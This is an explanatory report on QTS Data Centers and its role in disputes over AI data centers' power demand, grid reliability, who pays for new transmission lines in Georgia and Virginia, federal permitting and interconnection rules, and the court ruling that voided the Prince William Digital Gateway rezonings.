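# QTS Data Centers in the debates over AI's growing demand for computing, power and land

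## What QTS builds and who uses it

QTS is an American company that builds data centers and rents them to other companies, which fill them with computers. The investment firm Blackstone bought it in 2021 for $78 a share, or about $10 billion including debt. That was the highest valuation in the industry's history, according to Data Center Frontier's *Blackstone to Acquire QTS in Blockbuster Data Center M&A Deal*. At the time, hyperscalers (very large cloud and internet companies such as Microsoft, Meta, Google or Amazon) made up half of QTS's leasing, and the company operated a little more than 7 million square feet of data centers. It has since planned a single campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, with up to that much floor area. QTS now has more than 90 data centers running or under construction in 15 states, with a capacity of over 3 gigawatts, according to CommercialSearch's *Blackstone’s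 QTS Eyes $2.1B for Data Center Trio*. The city of San Diego draws about 0.8 gigawatts on average.

Four arguments about the growth of AI bear on the places where QTS builds. The first is that data centers are growing too fast for the electricity grid to stay reliable. The second is that households and ordinary businesses end up paying for the power plants and lines. The third is that permitting is too slow and the federal government should speed it up. The fourth is that governments could regulate AI through data centers. All four depend on who owns what inside a data center.

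### From farmland to bond

QTS starts a campus by buying land. At Fayetteville, near Atlanta, it bought 615 rural acres for $154 million, and the plan became public in August 2022 under the code name Project Excalibur, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. QTS then needs electricity, which requires a contract with a utility and usually new equipment to carry the power in. Who should pay for that equipment is disputed, and QTS now makes promises about it in advance. In *Data Center Campus*, QTS commits to fund "the energy infrastructure and electricity required to support the campus" it plans at Blakely, also in Georgia.

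QTS then borrows to build. In October 2024 it closed about $3.5 billion in construction financing for two Fayetteville buildings totaling 340 MW, according to Proximo's *QTS closes on hyperscale data centre construction facility* (2024). The money pays for the shell and the systems that keep power and temperature steady, while the tenant supplies the computers.

Lenders accept this because of the leases. In July 2026 the credit-rating agency KBRA (2026) rated debt on 12 finished QTS data centers in Virginia, Arizona, Texas and Ohio, totaling 493.5 MW. Hyperscalers with strong credit rent all 12. Ten of the leases are triple-net, meaning the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and upkeep as well as rent. Under the other two, the tenant still pays for power, taxes and insurance. Initial terms run from 15 to 20 years, with options to renew for roughly another 10 to 15. Electricity makes up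 three quarters of running costs, and tenants bear about 97 percent of the total, so a rise in power prices affects them far more than it affects QTS.

Once it has signed leases, QTS replaces its earlier loans with longer-term debt, to be repaid from the rent. In April 2026, two of its subsidiaries sold $4.6 billion of bonds backed by part of the Fayetteville campus. The proceeds went to refinancing earlier credit and to other uses, including payouts, according to the Moody's analysis in Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Tied Data Center Bond Sale Draws $12.5 Billion Demand* (2026). The bonds pay 5.7 percent, mature in 2036 and are non-recourse, meaning that if the project fails, bondholders can claim its assets but cannot pursue the rest of QTS. The law firm Paul Hastings (2026), which advised the banks, called the sale the first of its kind for a single data-center project.

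In July, QTS similarly added $3.25 billion of loans on the 12 data centers, bringing their total debt to as much as $7.6 billion, by KBRA's figures. That is about $15 million per megawatt. The debt is interest-only, so QTS owes the whole principal at the end. In KBRA's stressed case, the properties earn an average of $1.16 for each dollar of debt service during the first lease terms. That margin is thin, and full repayment still depends on tenants renewing. Some tenants can also leave early by paying a fee smaller than the loan balance tied to their lease. The lenders are in effect relying on demand for these buildings in the 2040s. One of KBRA's grounds for a downgrade is a change in technology that weakens the case for renewal.

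### Landlord, tenant, chip owner, developer

A data center involves four roles, though people tend to speak of it as belonging to one company. The landlord owns the building and keeps it supplied with power. The tenant holds the lease and pays the bills. The chip owner buys the processors, and the AI developer uses them to train and run models.

Three companies appear to share these roles at the Fayetteville site, which Microsoft calls Fairwater Atlanta. According to *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026), part of a database of large AI sites kept by the research group Epoch AI, QTS built the site, Microsoft is the tenant and owns the chips, and OpenAI is a likely user alongside Microsoft. OpenAI's use of this particular site is uncertain because Microsoft has named users only for its linked Fairwater sites as a group. Those users include OpenAI, Microsoft's own research team and its Copilot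 products, but Microsoft hasn't said which site does what. By contrast, Epoch AI lists Oracle as owner and OpenAI as user at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, while Meta is both owner and user of its Prometheus site.

The distinction matters because each role has different powers and duties. The landlord is bound by zoning votes, the tenant pays for the power, and neither necessarily chooses what model to train.

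Outsiders can struggle to learn who QTS's tenants are. In November 2025 Microsoft told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that its new facility was in Fayetteville but would not say where. QTS said that it does not disclose customers, and the county development authority, which had helped recruit QTS, declined to comment. The newspaper identified the site from permits, because the only occupancy and completion certificates of the right kind that the city had issued in five years were for the QTS campus. In the bond market, tenants' names are a selling point, and by the following April Bloomberg was naming Microsoft as a tenant in its coverage of the bond sale. GlobalCapital's *Rapid QTS data center deal both a warning and a sign* names Microsoft, Meta and Oracle among the tenants whose leases back QTS's securities.

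According to Epoch AI, land clearing began in April 2023, and two buildings were running by October 2025 with 321 MW of IT power, the power available to the computers themselves. Two more were running by June 2026, bringing the site to an estimated 636 MW and computing capacity equal to that of 769,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A separate Epoch table gives about 740,000 for the same date. Epoch puts the capital cost at $24.1 billion. Two more building shells were under construction on the campus in May, for a tenant that Epoch could not identify.

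### Reading the megawatts

IT power leaves out cooling and other overhead. To estimate a whole facility's peak demand, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless there is better evidence about the site. For Fairwater Atlanta, those factors give a peak demand of roughly 760 and 890 MW. All of these figures are for the most a site can draw, and a data center need not run at full capacity all the time. They are also outside estimates. Epoch expects about four in five of its IT power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which for this site means an IT power of about 450 to 890 MW.

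A few electricity terms recur in disputes about such sites. The grid is the network of power plants, high-voltage transmission lines and local wires that connects electricity producers with users, and its supply has to match demand from moment to moment. Engineers call anything that draws power a load. A large load is a customer whose demand is big enough to need its own study or rules. A federal proposal of October 2025 set the threshold at 20 MW, and Fairwater Atlanta's demand is about thirty times that.

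Before a power plant or a large customer can connect to the grid, it has to go through interconnection, which consists of studies, upgrades and agreements. Grid operators also plan for contingencies, which are sudden losses of a line, a transformer or a power plant that the rest of the grid must be able to withstand. Curtailment is a temporary cut in a customer's use or a plant's output to keep the system in balance.

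### Why the sites are so large

An ordinary data center runs many separate programs for many customers, and a slowdown in one hardly affects the others. Training an AI model, by contrast, is a single job. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes how each chip processes a slice of the training data and shares the result with all the other chips, and then they all update the model at the same time. One slow connection therefore leaves every chip idle. With 300,000 chips, a one-second stall wastes more than 80 hours of chip time. To shorten the distances between chips, Microsoft links them in racks of 72 and uses a two-story building.

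Developers need more and more chips because they have improved their models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data. Mark Russinovich, the chief technical officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says in the same announcement that training now takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that".

Microsoft spread the work across sites because of limits on land and power, although one enormous site would be the obvious choice on computing grounds alone. It connected the Atlanta site to a similar one in Wisconsin with fiber-optic cables that carry no other traffic. The cables are part of a dedicated network for which Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber. The delay between the sites is short enough for both to work on the same model almost in real time. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites together had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by June 2026.

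Microsoft says the linked sites finish jobs in weeks that used to take several months, though its announcement gives no benchmark for the comparison. The sites may not always work on the same model, since Epoch AI cautions that a data center can run many workloads in parallel or serve several users at once. If training across states works as well as Microsoft says, the size of a model no longer depends on how much power one utility can deliver to one county. This doesn't reduce the total demand for power, but it spreads that demand across more grids.

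Fairwater Atlanta became the world's largest AI data center by computing capacity in October 2025, with about 370,000 H100-equivalents. Ten weeks later it lost the lead to a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. Atlanta doubled in size the following June but did not regain first place, because Meta's Prometheus had already passed it. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and projects that another QTS campus, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will take the lead in late 2027.

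The seven-month doubling tracks the computing capacity of only the largest site at any given time, so it shouldn't be used to forecast demand on the grid. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the power used by the largest site grows more slowly than its computing capacity. Even so, in Epoch's ranking for November 2026, the New Carlisle site had passed 1,000 MW of IT power, and Microsoft plans more than twice that in Wisconsin by 2028.

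### What lenders will bear

QTS borrows to fund growth at this rate, and in 2026 that borrowing became more expensive. The April bond on Fayetteville sold easily, with orders peaking at $12.5 billion, and QTS paid 1.375 percentage points more than the US Treasury pays. In August it sold another $3.9 billion of bonds to build a Microsoft-linked data center in Georgia. Orders reached about $23 billion, yet QTS had to pay 7.228 percent, close to the rates on junk bonds, according to 鲍's article *科技基建融资代价高昂，黑石QTS以垃圾债利率发行投资级债券，认购达六倍* on a Chinese financial news site. Some of that extra cost presumably reflects the risk of an unfinished building. But investors had already been complaining that QTS issued debt too often, and they told GlobalCapital that famous tenants were not reason enough to keep buying it.

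In November QTS tried to raise $800 million from the private market, where life insurers and asset managers buy bonds directly and tend to hold them for years. It settled for about $300 million, made up of $100 million in seven-year notes at 2.45 percentage points above the benchmark and a $200 million bank loan still to be priced. *AI融资热潮下的冷信号* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, cites people familiar with the deal who said that some investors balked at the price and others had already bought as much QTS debt as their limits allowed.

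The $500 million shortfall is small compared with the more than $14 billion that QTS had raised earlier in the year in its larger deals alone. QTS had meant to use the money to replace an existing bank loan, which now stays in place, so the cut by itself stopped no construction. It shows that a lender can become unwilling to lend more to one landlord even when the tenants' credit is excellent. QTS could perhaps have raised the full amount by accepting a higher interest rate. Blackstone refused, the same people said, because investors would have used that rate as a benchmark for all of Blackstone's other borrowing.

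## Grid reliability and who pays for new power lines

The claim that data centers endanger the grid can refer to three problems. A region can have too few power plants to meet peak demand. It can have enough plants but lines that overload when a neighboring line fails. Large customers can also disconnect all at once, leaving more power on the grid than is being used. These problems need different remedies. For example, a new power plant relieves a shortage but does not stop a data center from disconnecting.

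### Shortages, overloads and sudden disconnections

Concern about power shortages comes mainly from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. Its chief executive, James Robb, told Congress in March that demand is growing faster than supply (*Testimony of James B. Robb*, 2026). In its ten-year assessment, NERC found that 13 of the 23 areas it studies face difficulty securing enough supply. During the winter storm of January 2026 and its aftermath, grid operators declared 26 energy emergencies, two of them at the highest level. They never had to cut off customers to protect the grid, but about a million people lost power because ice brought down local lines.

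The consultancy Grid Strategies considers NERC's assessment too pessimistic, partly because it relies on utilities' forecasts, which can count the same prospective demand more than once. A developer may ask three utilities for power but build only one data center. The near-term outlook has also improved. Skinner reports in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* that in November NERC put no region at high risk for the coming winter, though it put parts of the Southeast at elevated risk.

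A power line heats up as it carries more power, and too much heat makes it sag or damages it. When one line fails, its power shifts at once to the others. Planners therefore simulate each plausible equipment failure and look for overloads, meaning lines that would exceed their limits. An overload in such a study is a forecast of what would happen if certain equipment failed at a busy hour. The usual remedy is another line, and Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility, plans one near Fayetteville.

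Sudden disconnections, the newest of the three problems, happen because data centers switch to batteries as soon as the grid's voltage dips, and then to generators if the trouble lasts. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a high-voltage line in the Virginia territory of the utility Dominion. As designed, automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried several times to reconnect it, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

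Some data centers disconnect from the grid after repeated voltage dips, typically three within a minute, and stay off until someone reconnects them by hand. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that in one incident, about 1,260 MW of the roughly 1,500 MW of demand lost disconnected at the third dip and stayed off for hours. Frequency and voltage rose because power plants were suddenly producing too much. Neither reached a dangerous level, but operators had to lower the voltage.

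A larger event followed on July 22, 2026. A conductor pulled loose from another Dominion line, and within half a minute data centers cut their draw from the grid by 2,970 MW. This raised the voltage, which caused the loss of another 1,099 MW of load about a minute later, according to Dominion's preliminary findings, presented alongside Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of those two figures and about six times the IT power of Fairwater Atlanta. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability.

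NERC, PJM and Dominion have not named the data centers involved, so there is no basis for attributing either event to QTS. The equipment worked as its owners intended by protecting the computers. No federal standard required data centers to have what engineers call ride-through, the ability to stay connected through a brief voltage dip.

Binding rules are still on the way. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), that set out seven actions for grid companies, including modeling how data centers respond to faults and testing new sites before they start up. Companies had to report on their progress, but they face no penalty for ignoring the advice. NERC issued the alert because demand can fall within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses" (*Large Loads Action Plan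 Q2 2026 Update*, 2026).

Federal regulators then ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of December. NERC and PJM each sent the regulators proposals in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). PJM does not expect minimum ride-through requirements until 2027. Under draft rules that Wharton presented in August, owners and operators of data centers that use 50 MW or more and connect to high-voltage lines would have to register with NERC. As the landlord, QTS would presumably have to register as an owner.

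QTS is planning a campus in Hall County, Texas, with the energy developer Lancium, and the two companies promise to fund all the energy infrastructure it needs. Lancium plans to supply power from solar panels and batteries. The campus would also have a 1-gigawatt grid connection, according to the trade directory Baxtel. Batteries can cover a brief shortage and, with suitable controls, a voltage dip. They help less in a long winter freeze, and Robb warns against relying on solar and batteries at winter peaks.

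As a further safeguard, Texas law requires new customers of 75 MW or more to accept curtailment when the grid operator has to cut off demand, Utility Dive reports. In August the governor paused new data-center connections to the main Texas grid, according to *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026). The pause is to last until an audit is complete, which the grid operator expected by December, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

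### The lines at Fayetteville

In Georgia, the reason planners give for a new power line can help decide who pays for it. They gave different reasons for two projects near the QTS campus in Fayetteville. One is the Ashley Park substation, which takes power from an existing 500-kilovolt line and sends it through two new lines, each about six miles long, to the customer's own substations. A Georgia planning document lists this work as "QTS Fayetteville transmission needs". The other is a 35-mile, 500-kilovolt line from Ashley Park to Plant Wansley, a former coal plant where Georgia Power is adding gas turbines and batteries. The planners justify this line by citing "multiple thermal overloads that occur under contingency" and do not mention a customer.

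In January 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, asked the Georgia Public Service Commission, which regulates Georgia Power, to look into such costs. Its lawyer, Sherrier (2025), used Fayetteville as the main example in *Motion for Commission Oversight of New Large Load Customer Contracts*. Sherrier estimated demand there at 1,320 MW, assuming 0.2 MW per 1,000 square feet for a planned 6.6 million square feet. For the substation, Sherrier used $158 million, the price of a project for a 537 MW customer in another region. A regional cost guide put a 35-mile line at between $143.5 million and $178.5 million. The substation and the line, priced at the midpoint of that range, add up to $319 million.

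These are an advocate's rough estimates. The demand figure is plausible for a finished campus, given that Epoch AI put four buildings at 636 MW of IT power, but a ratio of megawatts to floor space is imprecise because newer chips use more power in the same space. The substation price could be too high or too low. Better figures exist, but Georgia Power treats the cost of its transmission projects as a trade secret, and the costs are redacted in the public version of the planning document.

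### Whether other customers pay for QTS

Cost-shifting means recovering from other customers the costs that one customer's demand has caused. To show it at Fayetteville, a critic has to establish three things:

1. QTS's demand caused the spending.
2. QTS's payments fall short of what it caused.
3. Other customers cover the gap.

There is strong evidence that QTS is the reason for the substation, since the planners put QTS's name on it. Niki Vanderslice, who heads the county development authority, said the site needed extra equipment because QTS chose a different utility from the one the county had expected, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The data center boom is transforming Georgia*.

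The long line is harder to attribute to QTS. On its project page, *Ashley Park*, Georgia Power denies building it for any specific customer. Other large data centers may be built along the route, and four QTS buildings were running before construction of the line began. CBS has estimated that data centers will take 70 to 80 percent of the line's power. *‘My childhood home is being taken’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Georgia Power could not confirm that figure. If CBS is right, data centers as a group are the main reason for the line, but QTS is only one of them.

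Georgia Power told the commission's staff in 2023 that its offers to large customers recover two kinds of cost. The new customer pays all local costs, which are for equipment that benefits it alone. It also pays a share of upstream costs, which are for equipment that also benefits others, and that share is based on the new customer's "marginal use of the system". Sherrier attached this explanation to the motion, but the motion describes upstream projects as ones that all customers pay for and leaves out the new customer's share.

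Even so, whether the line is labeled local or upstream greatly affects what QTS pays. Suppose, for illustration, that the long line costs $160 million and Georgia Power attributes 40 percent of its use to QTS. QTS pays the full $160 million if the line counts as local, but only $64 million if it counts as upstream, with other customers paying the remaining $96 million. That split is reasonable if Georgia would soon have needed the line anyway. If nobody would have built it without QTS, other customers have paid most of the cost of a line built for QTS. A finding that the line relieves overloads doesn't settle which is true, because a big new customer can cause the overloads.

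Outsiders cannot calculate whether QTS underpays for the line, because the line's cost, QTS's share and its contract terms are all confidential. There are two reasons to suspect that it does, though neither proves it. Georgia law lets large new customers choose their utility, so Georgia Power has an incentive to bid low and leave more of the cost with customers who cannot switch. Georgia Power also made its offer to QTS before the long line appeared in public plans in December 2024, so the offer may not have covered the line, although the utility's planners may have known about it earlier and priced it in.

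Other customers would not automatically pay for a shortfall, because Georgia Power's shareholders could absorb it. The company's lawyer told the commission in April 2024 that Georgia Power, "not customers, takes the risk" that the expected demand fails to appear. Georgia Power has since agreed to freeze its base rates through 2028. It plans to finish the long line in the second quarter of that year, so the question of who pays for it will come before the commission soon after the freeze ends.

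### Georgia's new rules

Thirteen days after Sherrier filed the motion, the commission adopted a rule for new customers above 100 MW. The rule lets Georgia Power charge them for upstream power plants and lines and for equipment at their own sites. The utility can also set minimum bills and sign contracts of up to 15 years, up from five, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *PSC Approves Rule to Allow New Power Usage Terms for Data Centers* (2025). Georgia Power must send each of these contracts to the commission for review. Sherrier had wanted the commission to examine the terms before anyone signed, and had objected that Georgia Power would decide when to use its new powers.

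In Fayette County, Georgia Power describes these protections as complete. Its area manager, Jeff Butterworth, said in The Citizen's *Georgia Power Pushes Back on Data Center Misinformation* that large customers "must pay all the cost that they bring to the electric system". He cited long contracts, minimum bills, payments for leaving early and financial collateral. But the rule covers new contracts, and Sherrier inferred that QTS had signed for Fayetteville by August 2024. If so, the rule probably does not govern the Fayetteville contract, although the older contract may contain similar terms.

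The commission's staff doubted that the rule was enough. In November 2025 they noted that Georgia Power had signed most of its data-center contracts before the rule took effect, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Analysts warn Georgia Power bills will rise* (2025). Georgia Power was then asking to add about 10,000 MW of power plants, batteries and purchased power. The staff found that signed contracts supported only a fraction of this and that the company's earlier forecasts had overestimated demand. They warned that household bills could rise by $20 a month or more. They advised the commission to approve about 3,100 MW outright and another 4,200 MW with conditions, and to reject the rest.

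Within weeks the staff and Georgia Power reached a settlement, and on December 19 the commission voted 5-0 to approve all 9,885 MW. About 80 percent of it is intended for data centers. Construction will cost $16.3 billion, and customers will pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the coming decades, including interest and profit, according to staff estimates in the Associated Press' *Georgia Regulators Approve Huge Electric Generation Increase for Data Centers* (2025). In return, Georgia Power agreed to cover the cost from 2029 to 2031 if the expected customers do not come. In the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025), the commission's chairman, Jason Shaw, said that data centers or Georgia Power, not existing customers, would pay for the new infrastructure. But the Associated Press reports that existing customers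 will pay for the part that doesn't serve data centers.

The settlement also includes a promise of at least $8.50 a month of "downward pressure" on a typical household bill in those three years. Georgia Power has since described this as a saving of $102 a year, but it does not guarantee that bills will fall. If other costs would have added $12 to a monthly bill of $175, the household would pay $178.50 instead of $187. The saving is hard to check because it is measured against a bill that no household will receive. The protection is also short compared with the more than 40 years it takes to pay off a new gas plant, and a data center on a 15-year contract can leave long before then.

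### Land and water

The Ashley Park–Wansley line also burdens landowners in ways that electricity bills don't reflect. Rachael Maszk, whose family lives on two acres in Fayette County, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Georgia Power wanted an easement, a permanent right to use land that someone else still owns, over about a third of the property. Towers and wires would replace the woods behind the house, and the family has asked the utility to buy the whole property instead.

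Hong reports that Georgia Power's plans would level nearly 30 homes and cross more than 330 parcels of land, though it is unclear whether those totals cover only this line or a statewide program of more than 1,000 miles. Georgia Power says that its offers start at 125 percent of a property's appraised value, and that it used eminent domain, the legal power to force a sale, only five times in the past year and never on a home. Those figures understate the effect of eminent domain, because an owner who knows that the utility can go to court is not free to refuse.

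There was a separate dispute over water. While Fayette County was replacing 33,000 customer meters, it found that some meters at the QTS site were not connected to the new billing system. A May 2025 county letter about the problem led to claims that QTS had used more water than it was allowed. A year later the county called the letter unclear and published a correction, *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* (2026). The county said it had billed QTS for past use at the construction rate of $6.46 per 1,000 gallons, twice the normal price, and that QTS had promptly paid.

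The county says QTS used less than 1 percent of the water system's production over the past year, which works out to under 173,000 gallons a day. By this account, the county collected its money late, but other customers did not pay for QTS's water.

### Virginia's regional market

Data centers in Virginia can raise other customers' electricity bills through a regional power market, which Georgia does not have. Georgia Power owns most of its plants, and state regulators set its rates. Dominion, in Virginia, belongs to the PJM market, where an auction sets the price that power plants receive for promising to be available in a future year. When PJM forecasts more demand, that price rises for buyers across the region, including those in states with few data centers, even if contracts make the data centers pay for their own lines.

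Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, estimated in June 2025 that data centers had added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for the year that began that month. The estimate includes data centers that PJM expected but that were not yet finished.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that states where electricity use grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to see smaller increases in average prices. This is compatible with the earlier, seemingly opposite finding. When a grid has spare capacity, new customers help pay for existing plants and lines, which lowers the average price, but when capacity runs short, each new customer requires expensive new supply. The laboratory's data also end before the costly PJM auction took effect.

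Georgia Power's promise of downward pressure on rates also depends on spreading fixed costs. But the company is expanding its capacity by about half, mostly for data centers, so its other customers can benefit only if those data centers pay enough to cover the cost of the new plants as well.

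## Federal permitting orders and the county vote that sank a QTS campus

The Trump administration considers permitting rules a main reason the United States builds data centers too slowly. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, as quoted by the law firm Mitchell Williams, it asserts that environmental permitting and other regulations "make it almost impossible to build this infrastructure" at the necessary speed. On July 23, President Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permitting.

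The case for these measures assumes that permitting is what holds data centers back, that federal law causes the delay, and that agencies can move faster without giving up protections people need. One way to test these assumptions is to look at QTS, which lost one of its largest planned campuses, in Prince William County, Virginia, in a fight over permission to build.

### What the July 2025 order changes

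The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* applies to AI data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power and to the things they depend on, such as transmission lines, gas pipelines, substations and chips. It lists power equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal energy but does not mention wind or solar. A project qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 MW of demand, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. An AI campus the size of QTS's in Fayetteville would meet both the investment and power thresholds, either of which is enough to qualify.

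Much of the order concerns the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before they act. Agencies can skip the full study for a "categorical exclusion", a type of action that normally has no significant effect. The order tells agencies to list existing exclusions that could help data centers and to work on new ones. The Action Plan's exclusions would cover routine data-center activities, according to Jones Day's *White House Releases Plan to Build U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2025).

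The order also narrows what counts as a federal action. Under it, financial help covering less than half of a project's cost is presumed not to give an agency substantial control, so the help alone does not require an environmental study. The government could, for example, lend $4.9 billion toward a $10 billion campus without an environmental study.

The order also gave the Army 180 days to decide whether data centers need their own nationwide permit, a type of permit that approves routine work in streams and wetlands in advance. Agencies are to review how ten years of common construction work would affect endangered species all at once, instead of site by site. The Environmental Protection Agency is to revise its air, water and toxic-waste rules to speed up permits on both private and federal land. A public dashboard can show each project's review schedule. The Interior and Energy departments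 are to offer federal sites to developers, and the Defense Department can lease them land on military bases.

Most of these instruct agencies to start work, and developers cannot sue under the order if an agency is late. The order does not mention zoning, the local rules on what owners may build on their land.

### Connecting to the grid

A separate federal effort concerns how customers connect to the grid, which states and utilities have traditionally decided, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has regulated interstate transmission. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider a national rule for connecting customers above 20 MW. Wright proposed charging them the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, and FERC asked for comments on whether customers who accept curtailment could get their connection studies within 60 days.

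According to its announcement, FERC took a narrower course on June 18, 2026, ordering six regional grid operators to defend their current rules for large customers or propose better ones. The operators had to address how quickly they study large customers, how they prevent cost-shifting, and how they treat customers who can reduce their demand or bring their own power plants. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested a threshold of 50 MW instead of 20 MW.

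The June orders did not by themselves change any operator's rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. FERC also avoided claiming the broad power over customer connections that Wright had proposed. Analysts told Bloomberg Law that this protects FERC, for now, from lawsuits over its authority (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, 2026). But FERC left Wright's proposal open, and Commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

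The orders apply to only some of QTS's sites. They cover PJM, and therefore Virginia, but not Fayetteville, because Georgia's utilities belong to none of the six regions. FERC also said it did not intend to disrupt agreements that large customers had already negotiated.

PJM had been working on its own plan for large customers. Its independent market monitor wanted them to wait until there were enough power plants and lines to serve them. PJM's board preferred to let them connect sooner if they brought new supply or agreed to curtailment, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*. PJM would cut off data centers without new supply before other customers.

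On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of this plan, keeping only two small pieces. It found that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). About ten days earlier, FERC had also frozen an emergency power auction that PJM had planned for data centers, Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) reports. FERC wanted faster connections, but in both cases it stopped PJM's attempt to provide for data centers.

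The grid operators answered the June orders in mid-November. The original deadline was in August, but operators could ask for a pause of up to 90 days, which would explain the later date. Five of the six had filed by November 19, according to Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*. PJM proposed to study new customers and new power plants together in a one-year review, while others focused on flexible demand, customers' own power supply and clearer costs (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

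A joint review is attractive because a plant and a data center near each other may need fewer new lines than either would alone. But *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026), written for a trade association of corporate electricity buyers, argues that combining the two reviews would slow both. A year after Wright's directive, FERC had competing proposals before it but no national rule.

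### The Digital Gateway vote

Digital Gateway was a plan for as many as 37 data centers in a largely rural part of Prince William County, near Manassas National Battlefield Park. It called for 23 million square feet on 2,100 acres, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Virginia Appeals Court upholds block on Prince William Digital Gateway project* (2026). Two developers divided most of the land. Compass sought to rezone 884 acres in the middle, and QTS, through companies called GW Acquisition, sought to rezone 876 acres to the north and south. The QTS portion had room for 10.7 million square feet of buildings, about 50% more than QTS plans at Fayetteville.

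The county board had cleared the way in November 2022 by amending its long-term land-use plan. Residents sued, arguing that board members had a duty to listen to and consider public comments. In July 2025 Virginia's Court of Appeals ruled that they had no such duty. The homeowners' association at Oak Valley, a nearby development, sharply criticized the ruling, according to Potomac Local's *Court Ruling Draws Fire from Oak Valley HOA Over Ignored Citizen Input* (2025).

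Rezoning the land required further votes, and residents had a stronger legal claim in challenging them. The appeals court's opinion in *Board of County Supervisors v. Oak Valley Homeowners Association* (Raphael, 2026) recounts the history of those votes. In November 2023 the county's planning commission recommended rejecting all three rezonings, one for Compass and two for QTS. County staff recommended the same, partly because the developers had not submitted exact building footprints.

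The board went ahead with a hearing on December 12. At the start, Supervisor Robert Weir moved to postpone it until the county had given proper public notice, but his motion failed 5 to 3. The board then heard six hours of presentations and more than 17 hours of public comment. During the night, the developers submitted revised versions of their binding promises to the county, which staff said they had been unable to vet thoroughly. The board approved the rezonings 4 to 3, with one abstention, and adjourned 27 hours after it began.

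Opponents thought the board was rushing so that its chair, Ann Wheeler, could vote before she left office at the end of the year and new members arrived. Supervisor Yesli Vega suggested as much during the meeting, and Wheeler cast the deciding vote. The developers later argued that a one-year limit on deciding their applications had ruled out a delay. The court rejected this argument because they had raised it too late and because amending their applications had restarted the one-year period.

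### Which notice rules the county broke

The county had planned to advertise the hearing in The Washington Post on November 28 and December 5. Its clerk sent the request on November 20 but did not confirm it by the newspaper's deadline of 3 p.m. the next day. After missing the first date, the county instead ran advertisements on December 2, 5 and 9, in violation of three rules.

| Rule | Who set it | What happened |
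|---|---|---|
| The public must be able to read the proposed ordinances when the advertisement runs | State and county | The clerk's office had no copies until December 7, after two of the three advertisements |
| At least six days must pass between the first and second advertisements | State and county | The second ran three days after the first |
| The hearing must come at least five days after the second advertisement | County | The December 9 advertisement, which the county wanted to count as the second, ran three days before the hearing |

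The county's notice was defective whichever advertisement counted as the second. The one on December 5 ran too soon after the first, and the one on December 9 ran too close to the hearing. Residents who followed the directions in the first two advertisements would also have found no documents to read. One of them, Kara Klaas, went to the clerk's office on December 4 and learned that the documents would not be available until December 7.

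Virginia law excuses a county when a newspaper fails to publish a notice that the county submitted correctly and on time. In August 2025, after a five-day trial, Judge Kimberly Irving found the county at fault and struck down all three rezonings. Judge Tracy Hudson had earlier concluded from the documents that the newspaper was to blame and dismissed a similar lawsuit.

On March 31, 2026, the Court of Appeals sided with Irving and held that the rezonings were void from the start. It also held that residents who had known about the hearing, or even spoken at it, could still sue over its faulty advertising, because the advertising rules protect the whole public. The judges took no position on whether the county should have data centers.

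The residents could sue only if they lived nearby and could show a harm that the general public would not share. Those who testified included a beekeeper with 25 hives and a mother who feared that the noise would upset her autistic son. The developers had promised to limit noise at the edge of residential land to 60 decibels by day and 55 at night, but the limits did not apply to construction or to emergency generators during power cuts. Their presentation listed woodland at about 15 decibels and conversation at about 60.

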